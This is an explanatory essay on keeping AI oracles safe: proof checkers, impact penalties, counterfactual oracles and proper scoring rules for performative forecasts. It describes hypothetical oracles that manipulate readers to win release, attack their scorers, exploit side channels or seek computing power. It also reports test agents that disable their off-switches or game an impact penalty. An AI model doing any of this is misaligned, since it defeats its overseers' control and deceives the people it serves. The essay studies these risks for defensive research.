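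Here "answer" is defined exactly, as a string of symbols that the checker accepts. The definition doesn't depend on what the reader already believes or wants to know. An invalid proof gets 0, however appealing it is. If the checker is sound, a 1 means that the theorem follows from the axioms, whatever the oracle's goals.

A 0 is much less informative, because there may be no proof, or the oracle may have failed to find one, or it may have found one and withheld it. An oracle with a long-term goal could therefore still influence research by choosing which theorems to leave unproved, much as it could with "undetermined". The guarantee also assumes that the checker has no bug that a carefully built string could exploit, which is a good reason to keep the checker short.

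The sceptic in the dialogue concedes that this system might work but complains that it is useless. The optimist suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The sceptic answers that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, spend most of their effort on thinking up theorems and much less on proving them. He guesses that having such an oracle from the start would have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but his own only a week or a month. The optimist then proposes letting the oracle suggest theorems too. But a machine that makes suggestions to people who design AI has a rich output channel again.

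That guess concerns one research programme, and other people do know which theorems they want proved. Sarma and Hay suggest that mathematical oracles could help prove that parts of an AI system function correctly. They report that, as of 2017, each step of a formal proof had to follow strictly from formalised axioms, and constructing one was often harder than doing the most rigorous mathematics on paper, so people mainly used tools for building such proofs to verify critical software and hardware. Someone also has to specify what "functions correctly" means, and a proof that a program meets its specification does not help if the specification leaves out what the designers cared about.

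Most questions aren't statements of set theory, including "Will I be well in a year?" and questions about which drug to test. Even some purely formal questions are out of reach. Jaan Tallinn's example of a hard question for Karnofsky's program was whether a given computer program ever halts. Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, discusses a program that runs forever if a certain theory stronger than the standard axioms is consistent. The standard axioms, if consistent, can't prove that it runs forever. He explains that Gödel's incompleteness theorem already guarantees that such programs exist. One of them lists the consequences of the axioms one by one and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, it never halts, but they can't prove that it won't. Even a perfectly honest oracle couldn't supply a proof that it runs forever, so the checker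 would stay at 0.

The checker also doesn't restrict what the machine does while it searches for a proof. A system rewarded for proving the Riemann hypothesis would have a better chance with more computers, and a valid proof receives a reward of 1 regardless of how the system obtained those computers.

### "And do nothing else"

The rest of the rule has to exclude such side effects. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review research on AI that achieves a goal while changing as little else as possible. They describe the field as an attempt to handle the "do nothing else" part of an instruction, which they find hard to formalise.

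Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom tried to express the restriction in physical terms in their 2012 paper. A box has walls, so it seems much easier to define than human welfare, but the rule still has to permit electrons that stray from any working circuit and forbid those that the machine aims at something outside. Waste heat and the laser raise the same problem. Electrons are identical, so the rule has to distinguish them by the pattern they form or by why they left. Asking why they left makes the definition depend on purpose, although it was supposed to be purely physical.

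A time limit such as "stop after an hour" has to specify how the hour is measured. If it refers to a particular clock, slowing that clock gives the machine more time. If it refers to time itself, someone has to define time in the terms the machine uses to describe the world.

The 2012 paper also considers what happens if those terms change. Suppose the designers define the box as a region of space that contains certain particles, and the system later adopts a better physical theory in which particles are no longer basic. It must then translate the definition into the new theory, and there may be several ways to do so that put the boundary in different places. A person would choose among them by remembering what the box was for.

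The paper also considers the broader requirement that an oracle have only a "limited effect upon humanity". This is closer to what people want, since they don't mind trivial side effects such as slightly warmer air. But somebody would have to define "humanity" and "effect", then decide how much effect is too much. The number of people affected is a poor measure, because an answer that leads to a cure for malaria affects hundreds of millions, while an answer that gets a technician to plug in a cable affects only that technician at first.

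### The circuit that became a radio

A search process has exploited a physical side channel in a laboratory. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, with a target of 25,000 cycles a second. Layzell gave a genetic algorithm ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination. The algorithm set the switches, measured the real circuit's output, and bred new settings from those that scored best.

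Rewarding only oscillation failed because random arrangements of transistors rarely oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output, even when it was only noise. The score added a bonus for a steady frequency close to the target, as long as it was above 60 cycles a second. This limit was meant to exclude the hum of the mains supply, which runs at 50.

Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they weren't oscillating stably. Layzell had excluded the one stray signal he expected, but these circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds that each measurement lasted, and the tracks of the printed circuit board acted as the aerial.

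Other circuits depended on their surroundings in stranger ways. Some used the oscilloscope as part of the circuit and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some oscillated until a colleague disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The researchers had trouble explaining even the successful oscillators. A simulation didn't oscillate, even though it included the stray electrical effects they expected in the hardware.

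These results show that a search can exploit a physical channel without understanding it or intending anything. But the circuits received signals and did not transmit any to influence the computers or people nearby. The experiment is therefore better evidence that designers overlook channels than that an oracle would use one to escape.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated search could hardly have produced the radio, because the experimenter decides beforehand how a simulated circuit and its environment can interact. This bears on present-day oracles because developers mostly train language models by scoring text, and the text scores the same whatever radio noise the hardware gives off, so the training doesn't reward a model for exploiting a physical side channel. It could if the score depended on something physical, such as how quickly the answer arrived. A capable system might also work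 out from its knowledge of physics that such a channel exists, and the experiment offers no evidence about that.

### Penalising impact

Instead of listing the physical routes out of the box, a designer can penalise whatever comes of them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI this utility function:

*U* = *u* − *μR*

The function *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures the AI's impact on the world, and *μ* sets how heavily impact counts. Because *u* has an upper limit and *R* has none, no success can outweigh a large enough impact.

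*R* compares the world with the AI on and the world in which nobody ever managed to switch it on. To make the second world a real possibility, the signal that starts the AI might pass through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The comparison can't be exact, because everything has some consequences. If the AI gives a fickle voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, and this changes a vote that settles a close election, the consequences are large but shouldn't count as high impact, because the AI couldn't have foreseen them. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare probabilities. One version of *R* uses millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and takes the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. Armstrong and Levinstein hope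 an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of these quantities.

This method is difficult to apply to an oracle because people want its answers to have consequences. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large *μ*, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until something useful happens. But the next step down might take the AI straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously, and there may be no safe setting in between. Merely reporting that the AI had produced an answer could affect AI research and economic policy.

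Armstrong and Levinstein therefore exempt the oracle's message, *O*, from the penalty. A second device produces a random message if the AI stays off, and *R* compares the two worlds on the assumption that the message was the same in both. The AI is then penalized for every effect except those of the message. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a precise version of "and do nothing else", but they say it doesn't make the message safe.

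The next proposal exempts a result from the penalty instead. People ask the AI for a stock tip, and a year later, if the stock has beaten a thousand others, they announce that the advice was good. Without the AI, a random pick would have had a one in a thousand chance of leading to the same announcement. The penalty compares the world in which the AI's tip succeeds with the world in which a lucky guess does. The AI can make success much more likely, but it has reason to avoid making the world differ from one in which people got lucky. This works best when a good answer could plausibly have come up by chance, which usually means choosing from a short list. It works less well for a question such as how to make a new drug, because a random message has practically no chance of containing the answer.

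Another proposal splits the answer between two AIs. Suppose people need two coordinates to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each AI supplies one coordinate, and its utility function counts only the possibility that the other AI is off. In that case the laser would miss no matter what the first AI wrote, so writing the correct coordinate has little impact. Together, the two correct coordinates save the Earth. The oracles that each supply five bits could collude because both gain from the combined message, but these AIs have no reason to, since neither utility function counts what happens when both are on. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

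### A penalty on gaining power

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures impact by how much an action changes what the AI itself could achieve, a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies the main reward *R* and a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward *i*, Q*i*(*s*, *a*) is the most of that reward the AI could expect to get by taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting optimally afterward. The action ∅ means doing nothing.

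```
PENALTY(s, a) = sum over i of | Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, ∅) |
SCALE(s)      = sum over i of Qi(s, ∅)
R_AUP(s, a)   = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)
```

The penalty adds up how much the action raises or lowers the AI's ability to earn each auxiliary reward. Dividing by SCALE keeps the result from depending on the units, and λ sets how cautious the AI is.

Turner and colleagues tried this in five small grid worlds, and it worked in all five when the AI could look several steps ahead. The AI reached its goal without side effects such as wedging a crate in a corner or knocking into a person, and it let people switch it off. In some tests, as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough, which suggests that an action that badly damages one goal usually damages many others. A version that couldn't look ahead disabled its off-switch, because the benefit of staying on came too late to be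 counted in the penalty. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method also scales to more complex environments.

The penalty for side effects has to compare the AI's action with doing nothing at each step. When Turner and colleagues instead used a comparison with a world in which the AI had never acted, the AI rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back so that it broke. An oracle with that kind of penalty might give a useful answer and retract it as soon as someone had scored it.

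The penalty stops an oracle from giving some of the worst answers. Consider the oracle that advises a researcher to connect it to the university's computing cluster. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and the oracle could achieve 10 on each if its screen stayed blank. Advice to use a faster algorithm raises one of these scores to 11, so the scaled penalty is 1/30. Advice to connect the cluster raises them to 16, 18 and 14, so the scaled penalty is 18/30. If the algorithm answer is worth 0.8 and the cluster answer 0.9, and λ is 0.67, the default in the experiments, then the penalty reduces their values to about 0.78 and 0.50, and the oracle recommends the algorithm.

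The penalty can miss the harm done to the patient. Telling her "No" makes her stop her treatment, but it leaves the oracle about as powerful as before, so the penalty may be close to zero. The designers could add her recovery to the auxiliary goals. If the oracle gets only one answer, "No" then counts as a change of 55 percentage points, because it lowers her chance of recovery from 60% to 5%. But suppose a second patient has already stopped taking her tablets and has a 5% chance of recovery. The oracle truthfully tells her that she would probably get well if she resumed them, she does, and her chance rises to 60%, which is also a change of 55 points. Dividing by SCALE makes the penalty for this second answer larger, if anything, because her chance of recovery starts lower.

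Counting only decreases would avoid penalizing the second patient's answer. But when Turner and colleagues tested that version, the agent disabled its off-switch, because staying on increases what an AI can achieve. That version also would not penalize the advice about the cluster. Neither version measures whether an answer changed someone's mind by informing or steering her, because both measure only what became possible afterwards.

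Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the method to language-model agents. They list three limitations of the original: designers have to compute the Q-values, have no principled way to choose λ, and get no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their version replaces the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models, and compares each proposed action with a cautious default. It then adjusts λ after every action:

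λ(next) = λ + *η*(loss − *α*)

The loss measures how bad the outcome was, from 0 to 1, *α* is the rate of harm people will tolerate, and *η* is the size of the adjustment. If *α* is 0.05, one fully harmful action raises λ by as much as nineteen harmless ones lower it. In tests on coding tasks, weaker overseers held back a stronger agent that the researchers had set up to misbehave, and the method substantially reduced ethical violations in text-based games. The observed rates of harm closely matched the targets.

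A guarantee about long-run rates suits errors that people can notice and survive. It is much less useful against an answer that gets the oracle released, because one such answer is enough. The adjustment also depends on someone recording a loss, and a skilfully manipulated reader probably won't record one. Overman and Bayati's overseers can score anything, so one could score answers for manipulation, but its designers would first have to define manipulation.

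## Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

A designer can try to make manipulation pointless instead of defining it. If influencing readers never raises the oracle's reward, a system that picks the highest-scoring answer gains nothing by steering them, so the output rule doesn't have to mention manipulation. The crudest way to do this is to switch the oracle off and end its episode before anybody sees the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this would be safe but useless, since an oracle that gets no reward for manipulating people would also get none for being right. The designer therefore needs a way to reward accuracy without rewarding influence.

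### Indifference and blank paper

*Thinking inside the box* had already raised the idea of making an oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answers. If an oracle expects 10 units of utility when people read its answer and 7 when they don't, the designer can make it indifferent by adding 3 units in the second case. But a fixed bonus still leaves the oracle a motive to choose its answer for what readers will do in response. To remove that motive too, the designer has to make the oracle's utility when its answer is read the same for every answer.

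Similarly, a commenter in a 2012 forum discussion suggested that an oracle should predict what would happen if it immediately printed a blank sheet of paper. It could also calculate what would happen if people read the prediction, and add a warning if the two results were very different. Someone else in the discussion objected that if answers were thrown away at random, the oracle would know that people were going to ask its next copy the same question.

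Someone still has to turn the English instruction "Predict as if you had printed a blank sheet" into a score. Armstrong and O'Rourke do this with their counterfactual oracle by arranging for the sheet to actually be blank some of the time.

### How the counterfactual oracle works

1. People express their question as a quantity *F* that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
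2. The oracle gives its answer, *o*.
3. A random device decides whether an erasure, *E*, takes place. The designers set its probability low.
4. If there is no erasure, they shut the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then does anyone read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the value of *F* to arrive from a source chosen in advance, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

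The reward rule is:

*R* = *I*ᴱ *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *I*ᴱ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation. Any strictly convex, differentiable function *g* (a smooth curve that always bends upward) supplies one:

*S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*)

The oracle's expected score is highest when it answers honestly. Suppose *F* averages 6 in the cases where nobody reads the answer. The expected score for answering *o* is then *g*(*o*) + (6 − *o*)*g*′(*o*). Its slope is (6 − *o*)*g*″(*o*), and *g*″ is positive because *g* bends upward. The expected score therefore rises until *o* reaches 6 and falls after that. With *g*(*o*) = *o*², an answer of 6 has an expected score of 36, while 5 and 7 each have 35.

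Because of the factor *I*ᴱ, answers that people read always earn 0. Only the erased cases count, so the best answer is E(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* given an erasure. In those cases nobody has seen *o*, so *o* can't affect *F*, and E(*F* | *E*, *o*) = E(*F* | *E*) for every *o*. The output *e*, which persuades a reader to release the oracle, no longer earns anything. When people read it, the oracle is already off and its reward is 0, and after an erasure there is no reader to persuade.

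This oracle would help the patient who asks "Will I be well in a year?" If she hears nothing, she continues her tablets and has a 60% chance of being well, so the best answer is 60%. She still has that chance after reading it. The flat "No" loses its advantage because that advantage depended on her reading it.

The oracle must not be able to tell beforehand whether its answer will be erased. If it knew that people would read the answer, it would expect a reward of 0 whatever it said and have no reason to choose the true answer. It also shouldn't be able to influence the random device, because it may prefer one outcome to the other. Suppose *S* is minus the squared error and the oracle expects its answer to be off by 2. It then expects −4 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, so it would prefer that people read the answer. Making the expected reward −4 in both cases would remove that preference,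 which is a second use of the earlier method of calculated indifference.

One erasure can cover many questions, with the scores added together. The oracle can also say which of several outcomes is most likely and how likely it is. It names an outcome *x* with a probability *o*, and the scorer replaces *F* with 1 if *x* happens and 0 if it doesn't. An honest probability has an expected score of *g*(*o*), so if *g* is increasing, the oracle does best by naming the most probable outcome.

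After an erasure, people would naturally ask a second oracle, but Armstrong and O'Rourke say they must not. If the first oracle anticipates this, its best answer describes a world in which people act on the second oracle's forecast, which the erasure was supposed to exclude. People want E(*F* | *E*₁, *E*₂), the expectation when neither oracle's answer is read. Under this rule, someone who needs a flood forecast has to do without one whenever the device happens to erase it.

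### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small scale. They invented 26 companies and trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict each company's profit. If an erasure hid the prediction, company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*, so the profits ran from 25 down to 0. If the public saw the prediction, investors and customers reacted to it:

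actual profit = 0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × prediction

The network learned only from erased episodes, and its mean squared error in those episodes fell to zero. Its error in the episodes where the public saw the prediction levelled off above zero, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't give that final error, but it can be calculated from their formula. If a company would make a profit of *u* without a published forecast, the trained network predicts *u* and the company makes 1.3*u*, an error of 0.3*u*. Averaged over all 26 companies, the squared error is about 19.

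The table gives further arithmetic that isn't in their paper, for a company with an undisturbed profit of 6.

| Announced profit | Profit if people read it | Squared error if erased | Squared error if read | Score if read, with *g*(*o*) = *o*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 0 | 3.24 | 57.6 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 20.25 | 0 | 110.25 |
| 25 | 19.2 | 361 | 33.64 | 335 |

The counterfactual oracle announces 6, and the company makes 7.8. If the designers instead rewarded an oracle for low squared error when people read its answer, it would announce 10.5, and the announcement would cause the company to make 10.5. An investor comparing the two oracles would probably trust this one more, because its record would look perfect.

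The last column shows that two scoring rules a statistician would treat as interchangeable can reward quite different behaviour once the forecast affects the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that minus the squared error equals *S* − *F*² when *g*(*o*) = *o*², and that the two rules favour the same answer because the oracle has no influence over *F*². That is true after an erasure. When people read the answer, the oracle does influence *F*², and under *S* alone the reward keeps rising as the announcement gets larger. Announcing 25 then earns more than announcing 10.5, although 25 is wrong by nearly 6.

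The experiment shows that the arithmetic works in a trained network. It provides little evidence about safety, because a network this small had no way to model investors or attack its scorer, and its training never rewarded it for influencing anyone. It does show the drawback of the design, which is that the oracle answers a question about a world slightly different from the one its readers live in. For the companies, the gap is 30%. It could be far larger for an oracle that mattered more. If a government has relied on weekly epidemic forecasts for years, a week without one is unusual, and a prediction for that week may be a poor guide to the others. A commenter on an early version of the idea noticed that the more good an oracle does, the less relevant its predictions about a world without its help become.

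Learning only from erased answers is also slow. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from one question in a hundred. Raising the rate speeds up training but deprives people of more answers.

### Incentive without ability, ability without incentive

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, checked the design with a different tool. A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem with nodes for the system's decision, its reward and everything else that matters, and an arrow from each cause to its effects. The system has an "intervention incentive" on a node if the ability to control that node would raise the highest expected reward it could get. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the node to the reward after the analyst has removed arrows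 that bring irrelevant information to the decision.

An ordinary question-answering system's answers affect the world, because people read them and act on them. The world in turn affects the system's reward, because it determines whether an answer was correct. The system can therefore gain by giving an answer that changes the world. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence as a result, and the company goes bankrupt.

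The counterfactual design tosses a biased coin to choose between two modes, and each mode removes one of these connections.

| Mode | Can the answer change the world? | Can the world change the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | Yes | Yes |
| Read mode (people read the answer, reward is 0) | Yes | No |
| Reward mode (no one reads it, a machine scores it) | No | Yes |

The system can influence the world only in read mode and has an incentive to do so only in reward mode, so it never has both the ability and the incentive at once. This holds however clever the system is, provided the diagram has an arrow for every influence that exists in reality. There are at least three that a designer might leave out.

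One path runs from the machine's hardware to the world. After an erasure nobody reads the answer, but the computer is still running and still has a reason to influence *F*. It could do so through a side channel, such as a radio signal that reaches a trading computer. *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018) proposes building an AI that is certain that nothing it does can affect the world it observes or its own internal state. SilentCal warns that the proposal is probably wrong in some way the author can't identify. The AI would write correct answers because that is its goal, without expecting them to have any effect. If it accidentally set up a network of hijacked computers that sent it useful results, it would look for another explanation for them. SilentCal doubts that this can work for a system that tries things at random and repeats whatever succeeds, because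 such a system needs no beliefs about causes. The AI might also still settle on self-fulfilling predictions, so SilentCal would combine the method with a separate safeguard for answers, such as the counterfactual design.

Even an erased answer can affect the automatic system that scores it. Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly assume that the oracle can't manipulate this system. The assumption is reasonable if the scorer subtracts one number from another and squares the result. It is much less safe if the scorer interprets free text, since a carefully written answer might make it award full marks. Everitt and colleagues mention a related case in which the right sequence of moves in a *Super Mario* game makes the game's software run arbitrary code, which could in principle let a player rewrite the score. If an oracle did something similar, people might not find out for a long time, because they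 have promised never to look at erased answers.

The third arrow runs from today's answer to tomorrow's reward. The design assumes that an episode covers one question. But suppose the oracle also values reward from later episodes, the device erases 1% of answers, and an honest answer earns 1 point when erased. Honesty then earns 0.01 points on average. An answer that gives up those points but influences readers in the other 99% of cases yields more total reward if the influence adds slightly more than 0.01 points to future rewards. If the device erased half the answers, the influence would have to add more than 1 point. So erasing answers rarely makes the oracle useful, but it also gives an oracle that values future rewards very little incentive to be honest. Whether the oracle cares only about the current episode depends on what it learned in training, and the reward formula can't ensure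 it.

### Questions an erased answer can settle

A machine has to score the erased answers, so people can ask only about things a machine can measure. The event to be measured also has to happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of "Will this medical treatment work?", which gets a useful answer only if people carry out the treatment after an erasure and let the scoring system record the result. The same applies to the second patient from the earlier example, who has already stopped taking her tablets. When asked whether she will recover, the counterfactual oracle puts her chance at 5%, which is accurate but doesn't help her. To learn what would happen if she started again, she would have to commit to starting again whenever the answer was erased.

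Stuart Armstrong ran a competition in 2019 to find out how much people could do within these limits. His forum post, *Contest*, offered $1,000 in prizes for questions to put to counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles (the kind that choose from a short fixed list). In his own example, a funder has a million possible projects on AI safety and wants to know which team is best. The funder commits to picking two teams at random if an erasure happens, paying both for a year and comparing them. The oracle has to name the team it expects to beat others most consistently. This lets people judge the teams' quality without seeing the oracle's answer. The method would be hopeless for training an oracle from scratch, because two random picks from a million teams include the named one about twice in every million erasures. It suits a system that already understands research and needs only an incentive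 to answer truthfully.

The entries were more ambitious. In one, the oracle had to predict the best posts on a research forum over some future period, and a machine-learning model would score how closely its predictions resembled the real posts. The entrant admitted that the oracle might produce text that attacked the scoring model, and suggested a simpler measure as a fallback. In another, the user promised to wait a week if the oracle stayed silent, then write the most useful message he could to his past self. The oracle had to predict that message, which might include lottery numbers or the locations of disasters.

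A third entry let people answer hard questions with the oracle's help. After an erasure, a person would work on the question, consulting the oracle on smaller parts of it if needed, and an automatic system would then compare the person's answer with the oracle's. Another participant worried that the oracle might shape its answers to the smaller questions to make the main answer easier to predict. The entrant replied that an oracle that optimizes only for the current question has no incentive to do this, and that one that optimizes for more is already a problem.

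The entrant who proposed the message design found a more surprising danger in it. The oracle predicts what people would write in a world where it stayed silent. If a hostile AI appears in that world during the week, it may write the message or persuade the user what to put in it. Even a perfectly honest oracle would then show the hostile AI's text to people in this world. If each week's message included the next week's, an AI decades away could reach the present. The entrant at first concluded that nobody should use oracles that output long texts. Others thought this too sweeping, and one pointed out that the hostile AI would have to spend effort in its own world to gain control of another in which the erasure never happened, which it might not care to do. The participants agreed on a partial precaution, which is that after an erasure, people wait *N* days before again using oracles that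 look *N* days ahead. This breaks the chain of messages, but an AI that appears within a single span could still get one message through.

This objection is speculative, but it reflects an ordinary limitation of the reward rule. The rule removes the oracle's own incentive to manipulate, but the material the oracle predicts can still be manipulative. An oracle that accurately forecasts next month's most popular political advertisement will display a manipulative text, even though it gains no reward from influencing readers.

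### Scoring forecasts that people do read

Erasure has such serious drawbacks that several researchers have asked whether a better scoring rule could prevent manipulation while people read every answer. They call a forecast that affects its own outcome performative. A forecast is a fixed point if it proves accurate after people have reacted to it, as 10.5 does for the company above.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that these rules generally fail to ensure accurate forecasts when a forecast can affect the outcome. A forecast is a fixed point if it is still accurate once its own effect on the world is included. For any strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which an inaccurate forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect the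 world, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

Their example is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces a probability *x*, the true probability becomes:

*f*(*x*) = *x* − 1.5(*x* − 0.1)(*x* − 0.6)(*x* − 0.9)

The three forecasts that come out exactly right are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a standard proper rule, 10% and 90% tie with an expected score of 0.82, so accuracy gives the AI no reason to prefer calm to a run. Working through the paper's formula shows that the AI can get the highest expected score, about 0.89, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true probability 94.6%. The AI gains because near-certain events are easier to predict, and it can make this one nearly certain.

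The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated effects, the average distance between announced and true probabilities was 0.10, on a scale where two opposite certainties are about 1.41 apart. For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues could make the error as small as they liked by choosing the right scoring rule. But such a rule has to reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, like paying a forecaster millions of dollars for precision near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and built a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model of yes/no forecasts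 with audits.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing the training procedure instead of the formula. The trainer observes what happened after the last forecast, treats that outcome as fixed, adjusts the forecast to fit it, and repeats. No step rewards the system for changing the outcome, but the forecasts can still end up at a self-fulfilling value. For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, they would go from 6 to 7.8, then 8.88, and settle at 10.5. In the bank example, a first guess just below 60% would drift down to 10%, and one just above would climb to 90%. It is an improvement that nobody has optimised whether the bank ends up healthy or ruined, but the result still depends on an arbitrary starting guess. The counterfactual oracle avoids this because it never learns from outcomes that its forecasts have affected.

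Another approach is to ask for a forecast conditional on the action taken in response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above one half. If an outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it, no forecast of that chance can be correct, because a high forecast leads to few cases and a low one to many. The forecaster can still say that there will be few cases with distancing and many without, which is true whatever the government does. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditional on. The bank is a harder case because readers react by withdrawing their money, and a forecast conditional on everyone doing so gives almost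 no information.

Conditional forecasts create a new opportunity for manipulation, as Boeken and colleagues show with an example from earlier work. In a medical version of that example, a ministry will adopt whichever of two drugs has the higher forecast. Drug A cures 50% of patients and drug B cures 25%. The oracle's score is minus the squared error of its forecast for the adopted drug. If it reports both rates accurately, the ministry picks A and the expected score is −0.25. If it instead forecasts 20% for A, the ministry picks B and the expected score rises to about −0.19, because B's results are easier to predict. Nobody tests the false forecast for A, since the ministry doesn't adopt that drug. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't rule this out in general, and they offer two ways to avoid the problem.

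In one, the ministry pays the oracle according to how well the chosen drug turns out, plus an accuracy bonus too small to affect the choice of drug. The ministry then has to put a number on every outcome, which brings back the task of writing down what people want. The other way is to stop rewarding the oracle for easy questions. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

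(*p* − *f*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part measures how wrong the forecast was, and the second measures how unpredictable the event was. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate the first part alone from repeated outcomes, and they use that estimate as the score. For the patient on tablets, the flat "No" then has an error of 0.0025 and "Yes, probably", read as 60%, has an error of zero, so the better answer gets the better score. But "You have a 5% chance" still scores equally well if it makes her stop treatment. The estimate also needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, so it would require a group of similar patients who were all given the same answer.

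*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) deals with the ministry's problem by asking two oracles and scoring each on how much more accurate it was than the other. If both lie about drug A and the ministry adopts B, they both predict B's results correctly and both get 0. Either could then do better by telling the truth. The ministry goes by the more favourable forecast for each drug, so an honest 50% for A is enough to get A adopted, and the oracle that said 20% loses 0.09 points to the honest one. Making the outcome more predictable helps both oracles equally, so it no longer improves either one's score. Hudson also found in a toy environment that training on this competitive score could remove manipulation a model had already learned. The main theorem assumes that both oracles know the true probabilities. The oracles also compete only over the score. If some message would get both released,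 and release is worth more to each than the score, they could both gain by sending it.

### Calculating the erased case

Erasure occasionally withholds the answer, so that the world without it actually occurs. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes calculating what that world would be like instead. Designers first mark part of the environment as a "delicate state", which the system shouldn't use as a means to its reward. For an oracle, this could be the reader's beliefs. The designers then reward the system only for the effects of its action that travel along approved paths in a causal diagram.

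The method compares a candidate action with a default one, which for an oracle could be a blank answer. A computer model of the situation sends the candidate answer along the approved path, which runs directly from the answer to the scorer. It sends the blank answer along the forbidden path, which runs from the answer through the reader to the outcome. For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, the model calculates that a blank answer would lead to a profit of 6 and scores the oracle's announcement against that figure. The oracle does best by announcing 6, as it would with erasures, but people can read every answer.

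A system trained this way has no incentive to control the reader's beliefs, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare it to an agent that doesn't intend to use them. Its answers can still change those beliefs by accident, just as the public still pushes the company's profit up to 7.8. The method also needs a causal model good enough to estimate what would have happened if the oracle had stayed silent. For a stock market or an epidemic, that is close to the question people wanted the oracle to answer. If the model wrongly puts the undisturbed profit at 8, the oracle scores best by announcing 8, and without erasures nobody observes what happens when the oracle stays silent, which would expose the mistake.

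## Defining manipulation and forbidding it

Short lists, impact penalties and hidden answers are all meant to make manipulation difficult or pointless without defining it. A more direct rule would forbid manipulation explicitly. Such rules already exist for people. Medical ethicists widely hold that a patient's consent isn't valid if someone manipulated her into giving it, and financial regulators prohibit market manipulation. These rules leave hard cases to a committee or a judge, and they differ from one another. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. A rule for an oracle has to settle such cases in advance or specify who will settle them.

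### Five answers to one patient

It helps to try every definition on the same cases. Take the patient who has a 60% chance of being well in a year if she keeps taking her tablets and a 5% chance if she stops. The nausea has worn her down, and she has decided to stop. Suppose half the people who decide this never go through with it. If the oracle says nothing, her chance of being well is then halfway between the two figures, at 32.5%. She asks the oracle about her tablets, and it might give any of these answers:

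- **A false statement:** "Nine in ten patients who finish the course recover."
- **A selective statement:** "The nausea clears up within days of your last tablet." This is true, but it leaves out what stopping does to her chances.
- **A frightening statement:** "Nineteen in twenty people who stop are still ill a year later. Picture yourself next winter, lying awake and wishing you had carried on." The figure is correct.
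- **A warning:** "If you stop, your chance of being well in a year falls from 60% to 5%."
- **A recommendation:** "Carry on with the tablets." She had asked the oracle to tell her what to do.

Suppose each answer works, so that she stops after the selective statement and carries on after any of the others. Most people would probably want a rule to forbid the false and selective statements and permit the warning and the recommendation. They would disagree about the frightening statement.

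### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

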